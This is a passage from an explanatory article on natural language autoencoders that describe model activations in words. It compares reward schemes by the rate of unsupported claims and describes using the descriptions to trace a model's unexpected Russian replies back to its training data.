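where *μ* is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that correctly says "horizontal" rules out two of the four. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the smallest possible error is still 2 and the true description earns nothing.

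An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the second network a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noise makes "up" and "right" hard to tell apart, the word "horizontal" now helps. The table compares the two rewards. A language model judged whether the source text supported each claim in the descriptions, and separately used the descriptions to answer questions about the text.

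| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, usual reward | Same, Flow-NLA | Questions answered correctly, usual reward | Same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The new reward reduced false and unsupported claims without making the descriptions less useful, but most claims still had no support. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the reward favours text that predicts the activation, whether or not the text is true. The figures cover only claims about the source text, which a judge can check, and not claims about what the model was "thinking", which are harder to test.

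Descriptions with many false details can still be useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B had to identify unstated facts about a text, such as an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with descriptions of a few activations than with the text itself.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions as leads. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. They advise reading the descriptions for broad themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens.
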